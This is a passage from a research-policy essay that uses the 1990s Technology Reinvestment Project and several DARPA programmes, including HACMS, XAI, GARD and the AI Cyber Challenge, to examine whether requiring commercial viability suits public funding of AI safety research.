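Procurement rules can also help. Once a firm has won a Phase I or II award through competition, an agency may buy the resulting technology under Phase III without holding another competition. A small company with a good monitoring tool can then avoid a long contest against large defense contractors, though it still has to find an office able and willing to buy the tool.

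Voluntary guidance can also support demand by giving cautious buyers a reason to ask for explanations or tests that no law requires. ObjectSecurity justified its language model project partly by citing a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that develops technical standards.

Laws and standards mostly create demand for tests of failures that experts already understand. A regulator can require a hospital to check its chatbot for a known type of error. Somebody must first discover the error and work out how to test for it, and the hospital has no duty to pay for that research.

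## The Technology Reinvestment Project of the 1990s

In 1993 the US Defense Department's Technology Reinvestment Project (TRP) began paying teams of companies to develop technologies that would both sell to civilians and serve the armed forces. It held three competitions and awarded nearly $1 billion, according to SSTI's *TRP Review Finds Benefits*. The TRP had nothing to do with AI safety, but it applied a commercial test and a mission test to the same projects, and its managers, auditors and critics left a good record of how the two tests affected each other.

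### Why Defense paid for civilian products

*The Technology Reinvestment Project* (1993), a Congressional Budget Office paper by Schmidt, described post-Cold War plans to cut defense spending from $332 billion in 1990 to about $228 billion in 1998, in 1993 dollars. The office estimated that the cuts would eliminate 1.4 million defense-related jobs between 1992 and 1998. In 1992, Congress created the eight small programs that became the Technology Reinvestment Project (TRP), but President George H. W. Bush's administration resisted carrying them out. President Clinton launched them in March 1993 with about $480 million for the first year.

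The Pentagon itself wanted lower prices. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Dual Use Research Project Report* (1996) gives the example of satellite navigation receivers for the 1991 Gulf War. Military receivers would have cost $34,000 each and taken about 18 months to arrive. The Pentagon instead bought commercial ones for $1,300 each and got them immediately. They weighed about a sixth as much but performed slightly worse.

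Jay Stowsky, an economist who had worked on technology policy in the Clinton White House, listed supporters with other aims in *The Dual-Use Dilemma* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997): companies hurt by foreign competition, defense researchers worried about relying on foreign suppliers, and unions and peace groups that hoped to save jobs. Clinton called the TRP "Operation Restore Jobs", but the officials who ran it never saw it as a jobs programme, and it was far too small to be one. It cost about half a billion dollars a year, while annual defense budgets were due to fall by about $77 billion between 1992 and 1997.

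The TRP's money came from the defense budget partly because Congress had set separate ceilings on defense and domestic spending through 1993, and only defense had much room left under its ceiling. A council of six agencies, including NSF, NASA and the Department of Energy, ran the competitions, while DARPA (then called ARPA) managed the programme. The programme therefore answered to people responsible for national defense, although many of its aims were civilian.

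### Earlier programmes that became military-only

The Pentagon had been investing in dual-use technology since the early 1980s. Its Very High Speed Integrated Circuits programme funded faster chips, and its Strategic Computing Program funded advanced computers and artificial intelligence. Stowsky considered both moderately successful at adapting commercial technology for military use. But the programmes drifted toward products that only the military wanted, and some manufacturers built separate production lines for them. Military and commercial versions then diverged.

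Stowsky traced the drift to how managers defended their budgets. They had to show that industry wouldn't do the work by itself, and the easiest way was to point to features that civilians didn't need. But those features made the product harder to sell to civilians, and without civilian sales the military couldn't get low prices.

The history of the chip industry shows how expensive this could be. In 1965 the Defense Department bought 72% of all integrated circuits, in a market worth $85 million. By 1990 the market had grown to $17.8 billion, and by 1995 the department's share was 1% to 3%. According to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, the department mostly bought special-purpose chips made to military specifications, so it missed much of the fall in prices in an industry it had helped create.

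The TRP's designers tried to avoid this by following the market. If private investment had already set a technology's direction, they wanted projects to keep to it and not redesign the technology around a military goal.

### The terms of an award

Applicants in the first competition had to provide evidence that their technology could sustain itself commercially within five years without more federal money. They also had to compete in teams. Expert panels judged the proposals, and the awards had time limits and technical milestones so that managers could end failing projects.

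Teams normally had to cover at least half of a project's cost. On average they contributed 57% of the total, or $1.33 for every TRP dollar. But Schmidt noted that some teams could count money from other federal agencies, or research costs that Defense partly reimbursed, toward their share. Teams could also contribute equipment, staff time or proprietary technology instead of cash. Managers said they would prefer proposals backed by a team's own cash, because those projects seemed more likely to reach the market.

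Cost sharing can exclude small organizations with good ideas. TRP managers set aside $7.2 million for SBIR feasibility studies and dropped the cost-sharing requirement for those studies because they thought too few small businesses could afford it. A non-profit AI safety laboratory would have the same difficulty with a 50% match, since it has little equipment to contribute and no sales revenue to pay its share.

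Universities could join a development team but could not apply without a company or a non-profit formed by companies. A university group with a theory of how AI systems fail would therefore have needed a corporate partner and a five-year sales forecast. The rules excluded most non-commercial research before reviewers could compare its value with a product's.

The five-year requirement may not have been strict in practice. One project, worth $1.5 million including the private share, developed a new kind of gear that could cut the weight of a helicopter transmission by 40%. Defense and project officials expected it to be used first in a new version of the Army's Apache helicopter, in about 2010. Reviewers were apparently willing to wait longer when a project had an obvious military customer.

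### What the reviews counted

By 1995 some members of Congress doubted that the military was getting much for its money. GAO examined 11 randomly selected projects and reported its findings to a Senate subcommittee (Cooper, 1995, *Technology Reinvestment Project*). Six aimed directly at a military need, such as a lightweight generator that could power equipment on the Abrams tank. The other five offered indirect benefits, such as expanding a civilian market to bring down prices or keeping a defense supplier in business.

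GAO checked the projects' aims, not whether anyone had bought or used the results. Its sample was also very small. If we treat it as a simple random sample, the share of all TRP projects with a direct military aim could have been anywhere from about 23% to 83%, so we can't tell from GAO's count whether the programme was mainly military or mainly commercial.

The Potomac Institute later reviewed 112 of the TRP's 133 technology development projects. SSTI summarized the results:

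- 33% of the projects had already produced something on the commercial market
- another 61% were expected to do so soon
- 33% had moved into military use, compared with an estimated 18% of projects under traditional defense research contracts

The first figure comes to about 37 projects. Even if none of the 21 projects outside the review ever reached the market, those 37 would be 28% of the total, a respectable result for a programme with many projects still running. The 61%, though, is a forecast of sales. Adding it to the first figure would imply that 94% of the reviewed projects would succeed commercially, which is hard to believe of research risky enough to need public money.

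The comparison with traditional projects doesn't show that the TRP's rules caused the higher rate of military use. The TRP chose teams that already had a product in mind and were willing to pay half the cost, so its projects were probably closer to practical use when they started. Traditional defense research also includes work on weapons, which can take decades to enter service.

The reviewers were not fully independent either. DARPA, which had managed the TRP, sponsored the study together with another Pentagon research office, and the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies thanked two former TRP managers for their support and insight. These ties are a reason to be cautious about the forecasts, though they don't make the count of products wrong. An earlier Potomac panel, also funded by DARPA, acknowledged that it had "to substitute extrapolation for hard data" because most products were still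 immature in 1996.

That panel also found that nearly every team could name a military use for its product, but that the soldiers or sailors who would use it had seldom suggested the idea. A team could therefore satisfy reviewers without having a military customer. The same could happen in AI safety if a company described its chatbot filter as useful for defense without finding a defense office that wanted it.

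### Infrared sensors and rescue tools

Infrared sensors detect heat, which lets people see in the dark or through smoke. In the early 1990s, military sensors needed cooling units that made them too expensive to issue to most soldiers, so the armed forces kept them for equipment such as tanks and helicopters. The TRP backed three approaches to sensors that worked without cooling. Loral Infrared & Imaging Systems led six other companies on one of them, an $11.5 million project funded by both government and industry. An Army night vision laboratory supervised the technical work.

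Loral's team planned to cut manufacturing costs and develop civilian uses, such as cameras for firefighters and traffic monitoring. Higher sales would lower the price enough for the Army to put sensors in rifle scopes, goggles and support vehicles. The commercial and military goals supported each other because both sets of customers wanted cheap sensors that didn't need cooling.

The technology did succeed. Firefighters now carry uncooled thermal cameras, and soldiers use them in weapon sights. *The Evolution Of Dual-Use Infrared Technology* (Oncea, 2025) includes the TRP in its history of how infrared technology moved from defense to civilian markets. But nobody has shown how much of the success was due to the TRP, or how much later it would have come without it. DARPA has since returned to the same problem, asking companies how to move a newer, higher-performance type of uncooled sensor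 into military and commercial products (*Military researchers eye uncooled infrared imaging technology for uses like night vision*, Military & Aerospace Electronics).

The failure was a $1.6 million project to build rescue tools. Hi-Shear Technology, which made small explosive devices for spacecraft and weapons, worked with the fire department of Torrance, California. They wanted to use the same technology in light, cheap equipment for freeing people from crashed cars and collapsed buildings. The military would benefit indirectly, because the project would keep pyrotechnics experts and machine shops busy while defense orders were down, until the military needed them again.

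Hi-Shear then decided that one of the tools would work better as a product without pyrotechnics. Since this removed part of the military benefit, DARPA cut the project's funding by $254,000 in February 1995. The project failed to preserve military skills, but the company had developed two metal-cutting tools during it and was already selling them, with about 32,000 American fire departments as possible customers.

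An AI safety company could make the same choice as Hi-Shear. Suppose it wins a grant to monitor chatbots by examining their internal computations, then finds that customers are happy with a simple filter on the output. The filter might be a good product, and selling it would satisfy a commercial test. But if the funder's purpose was to advance interpretability, the grant would have failed.

### The trouble with proving that a grant was needed

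Critics of the TRP argued that companies would have done the work anyway, so the programme merely replaced private money with public money. This is the additionality paradox, and the five-year requirement made the TRP easy to criticise on these grounds.

The teams gave mixed answers about whether the grants changed their plans. Stowsky reported that many said, unprompted, that the grant had only accelerated an investment they were already planning. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies found that most teams would not have undertaken the work without government involvement, at least not on the same scale. Both can be true, since a company that planned a small project for later might use a grant to start a larger one now. But these findings rely on what recipients said, and recipients have an interest in telling a government reviewer that the money mattered.

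Stowsky's main argument was that managers responded to this criticism by funding features that no civilian customer would pay for. They couldn't prove what a company would have done without a grant, so this was their safest defense. It made it easier to show that the grant was necessary but weakened the case that the product would sell. The same reasoning had turned the earlier chip and computing programmes toward military-only products.

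The National Flat Panel Display Initiative was Stowsky's clearest example. The government wanted an American flat-screen industry that could compete with Japan's. It offered research money to companies that agreed to manufacture in the United States and meet military requirements, and ran some of the projects through the TRP. The military wanted screens that worked in deserts and the Arctic, could be read in direct sunlight and in night combat, and came in unusual sizes. In one TRP project described by Cooper, the civilian market for flat panels was estimated at 20 times the military market, so these requirements suited a small minority of buyers. Stowsky feared that civilian companies would keep buying foreign screens while the Pentagon subsidized a separate industry for itself.

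This was a warning about what might happen, and Stowsky acknowledged that most TRP projects were still keeping to their dual-use aims. As a precaution, the managers had also funded competing approaches to batteries, sensors and displays so that they could move money between them as the technology changed. But Stowsky doubted that they could easily abandon an approach after telling Congress that national defense depended on it.

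Stowsky thought managers should have defended the TRP on the grounds that it brought new technology into use sooner. This argument could suit AI safety well, because a monitoring method that arrives two years earlier could prevent failures in the meantime. An agency wouldn't have to claim that no company would ever have done the work, but it would still need evidence that two years was a realistic estimate.

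Non-commercial safety research has the opposite problem. Its supporters can easily argue that no company would pay for it, but they can't show that it will support itself within five years. If a funder requires both, it can choose only projects that companies won't pay for today but could soon sell. Some projects fit, such as a prototype that investors don't yet understand, but most research on how AI systems might provoke each other, or on why a whole class of models deceives people, does not.

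### Congress asks for more military value

In September 1994 Congress barred the TRP from committing its 1995 funds until senior research officials from the Army, Navy and Air Force had joined the council. The services also had to help choose the technology areas and evaluate the proposals. In April 1995 Congress added requirements that military representatives make up a majority of each selection panel and that the Pentagon report to Congress on the military need each new project addressed.

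DARPA reduced the number of technology areas from 13 to 8 and brought in military officials to help manage 6 of them. It also stopped asking for proposals in technology deployment and manufacturing education, which it considered less relevant to defense. The funding figures in the table, which come from the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, add up to about $1.14 billion, somewhat more than SSTI's total.

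| Part of the TRP | Total funding | Example, with total cost | In the 1995 competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology development | $846 million | Uncooled infrared sensors, $11.5 million | Continued |
| Technology deployment | $233 million | An online marketplace for businesses, $12 million | Dropped |
| Manufacturing education and training | $60 million | A new engineering curriculum, $2.8 million | Dropped |

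The two parts that DARPA dropped had received about a quarter of the money. Their benefits were real but spread out. Hundreds of companies might learn a better manufacturing method, or a university might train engineers who later worked for many employers, but it was hard to name a weapon that either part would improve. Many useful kinds of AI safety work have the same weakness, including training researchers, maintaining free tests and helping small companies adopt known safeguards.

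But some of the deployment work survived the loss of Defense money. The Clinton administration had already planned to move most of the manufacturing advice programmes to the Commerce Department, where a similar programme was growing. By 1997 that programme had more than 40 centres in over 30 states, and the Republican Congress had chosen to expand it. The change of funder may have mattered little to companies that wanted manufacturing advice.

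White, Bell and colleagues (1996), in *A Survey of Dual-Use Issues*, blamed the shift toward military aims mainly on the Republican victory in the November 1994 elections. In 1993 Clinton had presented the TRP as a way to build a new civilian economy, but by September 1995 Vice President Gore was defending it as a way to keep America's military advantage. The election probably sped up the change, but Congress had passed the first restrictions two months earlier, while Democrats still controlled both houses. Stowsky put more weight on the Pentagon's funding of the program. The two accounts aren't entirely independent, since Stowsky reviewed a draft of the survey.

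The TRP also had few political allies. Unions and peace groups lost interest when it didn't quickly replace lost jobs, and many companies preferred the larger and simpler tax breaks that Republicans were offering. In the defense budget for fiscal year 1993, Congress had tried to direct about a quarter of the TRP's money to specific projects and technologies, but the council insisted on open competition. This kept out wasteful local projects but gave individual members of Congress less reason to protect the programme. The House voted to end the TRP in September 1995, and it closed a year later.

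The Technology Reinvestment Project's replacement was smaller and more military. According to Laser Focus World's *Dual-use technology is still big business*, companies still paid half the cost of each project, but the Army, Navy or Air Force now had to pay a quarter from its own budget, and a central Pentagon office paid the rest. DVIDS's *All Benefit From DoD-Industrial Dual-Use Partnerships* put the central office's budget at $30 million a year. Each project therefore needed a military service willing to spend its own money, which was much stronger evidence that the project would have a customer than a claim in a proposal.

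### Paying for research or promising to buy the result

The TRP subsidized supply by helping companies develop products, but left them to find buyers. Governments can also support demand by promising to buy a product that doesn't yet exist. Stowsky argued that this had worked better in the past for bringing military technology to civilian markets. The Defense Department and NASA launched the commercial chip industry this way, by guaranteeing a market for early integrated circuits at high prices.

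One TRP project shows what can go wrong when a funder pays to develop a technology but does nothing to create demand for it. A $2.4 million ship repair centre was using Defense Department money to test a cleaner way to strip paint, with recyclable steel pellets. But the Navy's own regulations barred it from using the method, and the equipment didn't suit the curved hulls of Navy ships.

Stowsky wanted civilian agencies to make similar promises. The TRP was developing a hybrid-vehicle generator that could make tanks harder to detect and city buses cleaner. Stowsky was confident that the Pentagon would buy the military version, but no government agency had a plan to buy hybrid buses. The Department of Transportation, for example, could have guaranteed to buy them at a high price for the sake of cleaner air. But this would have cost more than a research grant, and the administration was trying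 to make government purchasing follow the market, not steer it.

A purchase guarantee could help with some kinds of AI safety work. For example, an agency might promise to pay for the first test that reliably finds hidden sabotage in AI-written code. A company could then use that promise to raise money from investors, even if no private customer wanted the test. The agency would pay only if the test worked, and wouldn't have to guess which research team would succeed.

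However, the agency would have to define success before anyone had done the research. That was possible for chips, because engineers could measure their speed, size and reliability. It might be possible for a sabotage test too, if the agency kept a secret collection of sabotaged programs to run it on. But nobody can write a useful purchase order for an unknown explanation of why models deceive people. Research at that stage needs a grant, and a promise to buy can help only after somebody has turned the explanation into a test.

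### How much of this applies to AI safety

The TRP's admission rules are the easiest part of its history to apply to AI safety. Any funder that demands evidence of commercial success within five years will exclude research that has nothing to sell, in AI as in engines. The political lesson probably applies too, because the American Defense Department still has to justify its research to Congress. If it funds AI safety from its own budget, managers will have a reason to emphasize military uses, and work with widely shared benefits will be harder to defend. But the TRP was one programme in an unusual period, and a department that badly wanted reliable AI might protect its safety research more firmly than the Pentagon protected engineering courses in 1995.

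The comparison with AI safety research is weaker where it depends on manufacturing. Infrared sensors became useful to more soldiers as factories made them more cheaply, but a finding about AI deception doesn't need mass production because anyone can copy it almost for free. Separate production lines are also less of a danger for software, since a company can often adapt a monitoring tool for the military without changing the version it sells to banks. The two versions might still diverge if engineers improved the military one using classified data they couldn't share with the civilian team.

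We can learn almost nothing about non-commercial safety research from the TRP's success rates, because its development projects all aimed at a product from the start. Its education projects are a closer match, since they produced knowledge and trained people rather than making things to sell. The Potomac Institute left them out of its review, so there is no comparable count of what they achieved before DARPA stopped funding new ones.

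## DARPA programmes that reached a market and those that did not

DARPA managed the Technology Reinvestment Project, but the agency doesn't usually require a five-year sales forecast. Its managers choose a technical goal, pay companies and universities to reach it, and look for a buyer during the work or afterwards. Several finished DARPA programmes dealt with problems close to AI safety, so we can check whether anyone used the results of research that didn't have to pass a commercial test at the start.

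### A technical goal before a buyer

DARPA usually hires programme managers for terms of three to five years. According to *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs* (Cheney and Van Atta, 2019), a manager typically begins by learning from the armed forces what they need and from researchers what might be possible, then designs a programme with ambitious technical goals, a deadline and a budget.

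To win approval for a programme, a DARPA manager should be able to answer a list of questions that George Heilmeier wrote when he ran the agency in the 1970s. They cover what is new in the approach, what it will cost, how long it will take and how to check whether it worked. The closest to a market question is "Who cares?", which a manager can answer by describing a military problem. NSF's small business reviewers also want a business model and a lasting competitive advantage.

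DARPA's mission test is looser than the one for Strategic Breakthrough Awards because no military service has to include the technology in its spending plans. In 1957, Defense Secretary Neil McElroy wanted such an agency to make sure "no important thing remains undone because it does not fit somebody's mission", according to *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson, 2001), a Potomac Institute study that DARPA paid for.

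One of Richardson's examples is the rifle that became the M-16. It was lighter and fired smaller bullets, and the Army rejected it in the early 1960s. DARPA demonstrated it anyway, in a programme that probably cost less than $1 million, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara overruled the Army. The military later spent $2 billion to $3 billion on the M-16. If DARPA had needed the Army's agreement first, it would have had to drop the idea.

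DARPA sometimes insists on a customer before it spends heavily. In 1975 Heilmeier refused to go ahead with a prototype stealth aircraft unless the Air Force backed it. The Air Force doubted that the plane would be useful, and agreed only after senior officials promised that the money wouldn't come from its existing programmes, such as the F-16 fighter. DARPA had already paid for the early design studies by then, so its demand for a customer came after the cheap, exploratory stage, whereas SBIR reviewers start asking about customers in Phase I.

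### How often the results find users

A research result transitions when an agency, the military or a commercial buyer starts using it. GAO tried to find out how often this happened in the 150 programmes DARPA completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014, but couldn't calculate a reliable rate because DARPA defined and recorded transitions inconsistently (*Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, 2015).

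Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) gives an example from the GAO study, a DARPA programme that looked for ways to keep algae and barnacles off ships. DARPA counted it as a transition because the work had moved on to further development, but GAO counted it as a failure because the funding for that development had ended.

GAO then studied a random sample of ten programmes and identified four factors behind success:

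- military or commercial demand for the planned technology
- a link to a research area in which DARPA had a lasting interest
- active collaboration with the organizations that might use the result
- achievement of clearly defined technical goals

GAO considered demand for the technology and DARPA's lasting interest in related research the most important factors in a programme's success, and both were generally evident when a programme began. This partly supports commercial tests, since it suggests that a funder can often recognise demand in advance. But military demand counted as much as commercial demand, so a safety project with no private buyer could still meet both conditions if an agency wanted the result and kept funding related work.

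The sample was small, though, and the auditors already knew how each programme had turned out when they looked for explanations. Hindsight makes it easy to find signs of early demand for a technology that people later bought.

GAO also criticised DARPA for treating the transition of technology into use as a secondary priority. DARPA gave its managers little training in transition and didn't regularly review their transition plans. It stayed out of most Defense Department transition schemes, saying their requirements were hard to meet within its three- to five-year programmes. The exceptions were the small business programmes, which the law requires it to run.

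The Defense Department rejected GAO's advice, and GAO eventually closed all three of its recommendations as not implemented. One was to publish more technical data from completed programmes. Publication matters for safety research because other developers can't use results that stay in a contractor's files.

A low transition rate wouldn't necessarily mean that DARPA was doing badly. An earlier GAO review covered defense programmes designed to move technology into use, most of which chose technology that was already fairly mature. The programmes reported an average transition rate of over 70%. A funder can raise its rate by choosing projects that are almost finished, and requiring commercial viability encourages it to do so.

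### Counting the failures too

Lists of DARPA's achievements usually include the Internet and stealth aircraft, and can make its method look better than it is. Cheney and Van Atta warn that the agency publicises its successes more than its failures, and that this affects which programmes outsiders can study.

Richardson and two co-authors followed all 18 of the new initiatives they identified from fiscal year 1991. Twelve had transitioned by 2001, a rate of 67%. The other six had failed or were still in development. Five of the 18 were meant to insert technology into military systems, and four were consortia that shared costs with industry. Without those nine, the rate falls to five out of nine, or 56%.

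Even 56% would be high for risky research. A study of commercial product development suggested that 18% to 25% was normal for projects at a similar stage. But Richardson counted a technology as transitioned if the military had adopted it in a major development programme, even if no soldier had used it yet. The 1991 programmes may also have been unusually safe. Eight of the twelve successes were rated in the lowest of three impact categories, and none in the highest.

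The study also found that lists of successes miss ordinary successes as well as failures. Its earlier list of products that transitioned in the 1990s, compiled before the close look at 1991, included only half of the twelve. DARPA managers leave after a few years, and contractors often don't mention who paid for the early work. For the agency's first forty years, the study could document 124 unclassified products that reached the military, or about three a year.

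They sorted the products of the 1990s by the path each one took:

| Path | Share of products | Who paid for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| From DARPA straight to a military buyer | 60% | The Army, Navy or Air Force |
| Through a company | 30% | The company, then the military |
| Through a military laboratory | 10% | The laboratory, then the military |

Products that went through a company had the highest average impact in the study's subjective ratings, and those that went through military laboratories had the lowest. The company path suited technology with civilian uses. All three paths end with a military system, so the study would not count a safety finding that AI developers read and applied to their own models.

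Nearly 90% of the successful products had been demonstrated at least as a prototype in realistic conditions before they left DARPA. Reaching that point can cost far more than the original research. DARPA spent nearly $200 million over more than 15 years on superconductors that work at relatively high temperatures. Early development accounted for 10% to 20% of that money, and the rest went on testing the materials for particular uses. If a government funds only the discovery and no company will pay for the later work, the discovery may never be used.

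### Four programmes close to AI safety

Four finished programmes show that such research can reach its users in very different ways. Three of them are High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) and Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD).

| Programme | Aim | How people use the results | Who maintains or sells them |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS, 2012–2017 | Vehicle software with mathematical proofs of security | Free software, paid services and trained specialists | The seL4 Foundation and companies such as Proofcraft and DornerWorks |
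| XAI, 2017–2021 | AI systems whose decisions users can understand | Research papers and a free toolkit | Kitware, for part of the toolkit |
| GARD, 2019–2024 | Machine learning that resists deceptive inputs | Free tools for testing models | A Linux Foundation project that IBM started |
| AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025 | Automatic repair of software flaws | Free software and the teams' own expertise | The competing teams, such as Trail of Bits |

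### HACMS and software that comes with a proof

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a program does what its designers specified. HACMS researchers used them on vehicles that outsiders might try to take over remotely. At the start, professional testers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle in the programme. One group then rewrote most of the software on a small quadcopter, and the testers could not break in again after six weeks of trying.

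The group went on to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry pilots. This time the testers began with full control of one part of the mission computer, which ran ordinary unproven software. They could disrupt that part but couldn't break out of it or affect the flight. In *The HACMS program*, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), three of the program's managers, compare the approach to strengthening an old building against earthquakes, because engineers can protect a system without replacing everything in it.

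HACMS researchers also built software proven to keep an aircraft inside a set area even if the aircraft's other software misbehaves. Engineers could put similar limits around a neural network that they can't fully explain. But the proofs cover only what the designers specified, and they assume, for example, that the hardware works correctly. They also wouldn't reveal why a network had tried to exceed its limits.

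The aircraft group included Boeing, the aviation company Rockwell Collins, the research firm Galois and the University of Minnesota. Its work cost $18 million over four and a half years, according to *SMACCM*, an account by Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group that supplied the operating system. The whole programme cost more because a second group worked on ground vehicles.

This group might have passed a commercial test, because its members included two large aircraft companies and, as Aviation Today (2016) reported, DARPA wanted to pass the technology to both defense and commercial users. A small firm with the same idea would have had more trouble convincing reviewers. DARPA wanted open-source components, which competitors could copy, and in 2006 the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. Fisher and colleagues thought that full proofs would probably always be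 too expensive for some industries, such as online entertainment, unless regulation, liability or insurance required them.

Other governments had also already paid for the riskiest research before HACMS began. Fisher and colleagues say that two earlier results were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the programme. One was seL4, a small operating system core that keeps programs separate from each other, and the other was CompCert, a tool proven to translate code correctly into machine instructions. They came from public research institutes in Australia and France. Writing seL4 took two person-years, proving it correct took eleven more, and the team spent another nine on its methods and tools. A company looking for revenue within five years would have had little reason to pay for that, so this early research was the part most likely to fail a commercial test.

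### Who keeps seL4 going

The developers of seL4 released its code and proofs as free software in 2014. A non-profit foundation now coordinates work on seL4, with support from the Linux Foundation. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Real-world engagement*, some of the original researchers founded Proofcraft, which sells support and verification. The engineering firm DornerWorks helps customers build seL4 into their products. *seL4 15.0.0* (Lyons, McLeod and colleagues, 2026) lists contributors from Proofcraft, the software company Kry10 and the University of New South Wales, among others.

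New companies are still adopting seL4. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that Neutrality, a European firm, is using it to build a cloud hosting service that can prove each customer's work is isolated from the others'. But DARPA still pays for some of seL4's proofs. Proofcraft is extending one of them to another type of processor under PROVERS, a DARPA programme that also develops tools for engineers who aren't specialists in formal methods.

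Even formally verified software needs maintenance. The seL4 releases in 2026 included fixes for problems in code that the proofs don't cover. The AI company Anthropic had reported some of these problems. A customer who treated the original proof as a finished product would have missed the fixes.

HACMS also depended on the government to create demand. Its managers hoped that military buyers would start requiring proofs, so that contractors would learn to produce them and then use the same skills on insulin pumps and pacemakers. Congress took a small step towards this when it directed the Defense Department to study HACMS and similar methods (Fisher, *Formal Methods at Scale*). Yet in 2025, eight years after HACMS ended, DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* was still urging the department to adopt the tools. It listed the shortage of trained people and the high initial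 effort among the drawbacks.

DARPA's *HACMS* says the programme's tools have reached parts of the government and both defense and commercial industry, but doesn't estimate how many products use them. In 2023 DARPA gave HACMS an award as its most influential programme from ten years earlier, so we shouldn't expect a typical safety programme to do as well.

### XAI and explanations for people who aren't experts

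Gunning's 2016 briefing to possible applicants, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, divided the work into explainable models, ways of presenting explanations and the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha say in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* that the programme aimed to help users understand AI systems and trust them appropriately. This could mean trusting a system less. For example, an analyst who learns that a model identified a tank from the surrounding trees should check its other answers more carefully.

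DARPA wanted explanations for the people who use AI as well as those who build it, and it required user studies to check whether the explanations helped. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), written by participants in the programme, describes how hard it was to design explanations for people who weren't AI experts and to find reasonable ways to measure whether the explanations worked.

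These studies are useful to anyone who builds an explanation tool, including the researchers' competitors. A firm would struggle to sell the finding that a popular kind of explanation doesn't help users, and a company that sells such explanations might prefer not to check. If funding had required commercial viability, a tool that explains loan decisions to a bank would probably have qualified, but most of the psychology research would not.

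The XAI programme's clearest effect was on research. The term "XAI" was in use by 2004 but became popular after DARPA described its programme, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Interest was growing anyway as neural networks improved and Europeans debated a legal right to an explanation, so it is hard to say how many later papers DARPA caused.

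At the end of the XAI programme, DARPA paid for a public toolkit that collected its results. The software company Kitware has maintained the part that highlights which areas of an image influenced a model's answer, with later funding from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. That part is useful, but much narrower than the programme's original aim. XAI's software didn't lead to a business comparable to the one that grew up around seL4.

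The gap is partly due to how exactly each goal can be defined. An engineer can specify what it means for one program to be unable to interfere with another, then prove that a system meets that specification. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a good explanation, so a buyer can't easily tell whether a tool provides one. Requiring commercial viability would have made this worse if it had encouraged researchers to sell explanations that users liked without checking their accuracy.

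### GARD and the limits of a missed goal

Small changes to an image, sometimes too small for a person to notice, can make a machine learning model misidentify what the image shows. When DARPA's GARD programme began in 2019, researchers had proposed many defenses against particular kinds of deception, but others kept finding ways around them. DARPA wanted a theory of what makes a model robust, defenses that worked against many kinds of deception, and a fair way to test them.

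GARD didn't find a general defense, and its most lasting results were tools for testing existing ones. One was the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, free software that IBM first released in 2018. DARPA paid for some of its later development, and IBM handed it to the Linux Foundation in 2020. Others included a platform for running standard tests and a set of photographs of physical objects designed to mislead models. In 2024 DARPA began passing GARD's work to the same Pentagon office that has supported the XAI toolkit.

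As with HACMS, DARPA improved software that already existed. IBM had started the toolbox without GARD's money, so the programme may have partly paid for work IBM would have done anyway. But IBM had little reason to fund a neutral comparison that might show a rival's defense to be better than its own, and such comparisons are often what buyers need most.

Under a commercial test, reviewers might well have funded GARD's tools for protecting a company's models, because firms such as HiddenLayer have since found customers for that kind of product. The theory would have been much harder to justify, as would the tests, which the organisers gave away. Yet the tests are the part of GARD that outsiders can still use, even though the search for a general defense fell short. DARPA would have missed this benefit if it had judged the programme only on whether someone bought a defense.

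### The AI Cyber Challenge and a market that already existed

DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge in 2023 and held the final in August 2025. Teams built AI systems to find and repair software flaws without human help. The challenge focused on free software that many important services depend on but that is often maintained by small groups of volunteers. DARPA offered $29.5 million in prizes, including $7 million to help small companies compete.

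In the final, the teams' systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per task, which is cheap compared with paying a specialist. Team Atlanta, a group of university and Samsung researchers, won the $4 million first prize.

This programme would have passed a commercial test most easily of the four. Companies already pay people to find and repair flaws in their software, so a team could have named its customers and estimated their savings. For the same reason, the additionality paradox applies most strongly to this programme. AI companies and security firms were working on automatic repair during the challenge, so some of the progress would have come without the prizes.

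The prizes may have had more effect on who can use the results. DARPA had the finalists release their systems as free software, so volunteers can run them without buying a licence. Trail of Bits, the security company that came second, adapted its system after the final to run on an ordinary laptop. Under SBIR, each firm could have kept its system private, and the volunteers who most needed help would have been the least able to pay for it.

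Finding a flaw doesn't help much unless someone checks and installs the repair, though. After the final, DARPA and a federal health research agency added $1.4 million to help teams apply their systems to important software. That is about a twentieth of the prize money, a much smaller proportion than the superconductor programme spent on later testing relative to research. But software is cheaper to adapt than a new material, and the teams had working systems from the start.

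### Paying for research after the programme ends

Free software let people use all four programmes' results without buying them, but somebody still has to maintain it. AI tools need more maintenance than most software because the models change so quickly. Companies that need reliable software fund part of seL4's maintenance by paying for services, and another government office has funded the XAI toolkit's. A volunteer can keep a small package running but is unlikely to repeat a large user study every time a new model appears.

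DARPA could wait until halfway through a programme, when researchers know roughly what they will produce, to ask who will maintain the result. It could then set aside money if no company will. A firm with customers might maintain a robustness tool, while a university or a public testing agency might maintain a finding about how people misunderstand AI explanations. Asking at this stage, rather than applying a commercial test at the start, would leave room for exploratory work and still allow time to find a maintainer before the programme manager leaves.

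## Public safety research funded without a commercial test

Commercial tests can leave non-commercial safety research without money only if other funders also turn it down. American, British and Canadian agencies have recently begun to fund AI safety research without asking whether the results will sell. Their budgets are small and some programmes have barely started, but their rules give a good idea of what public funders ask for instead of commercial viability.

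### AI Forge and the problems companies neglect

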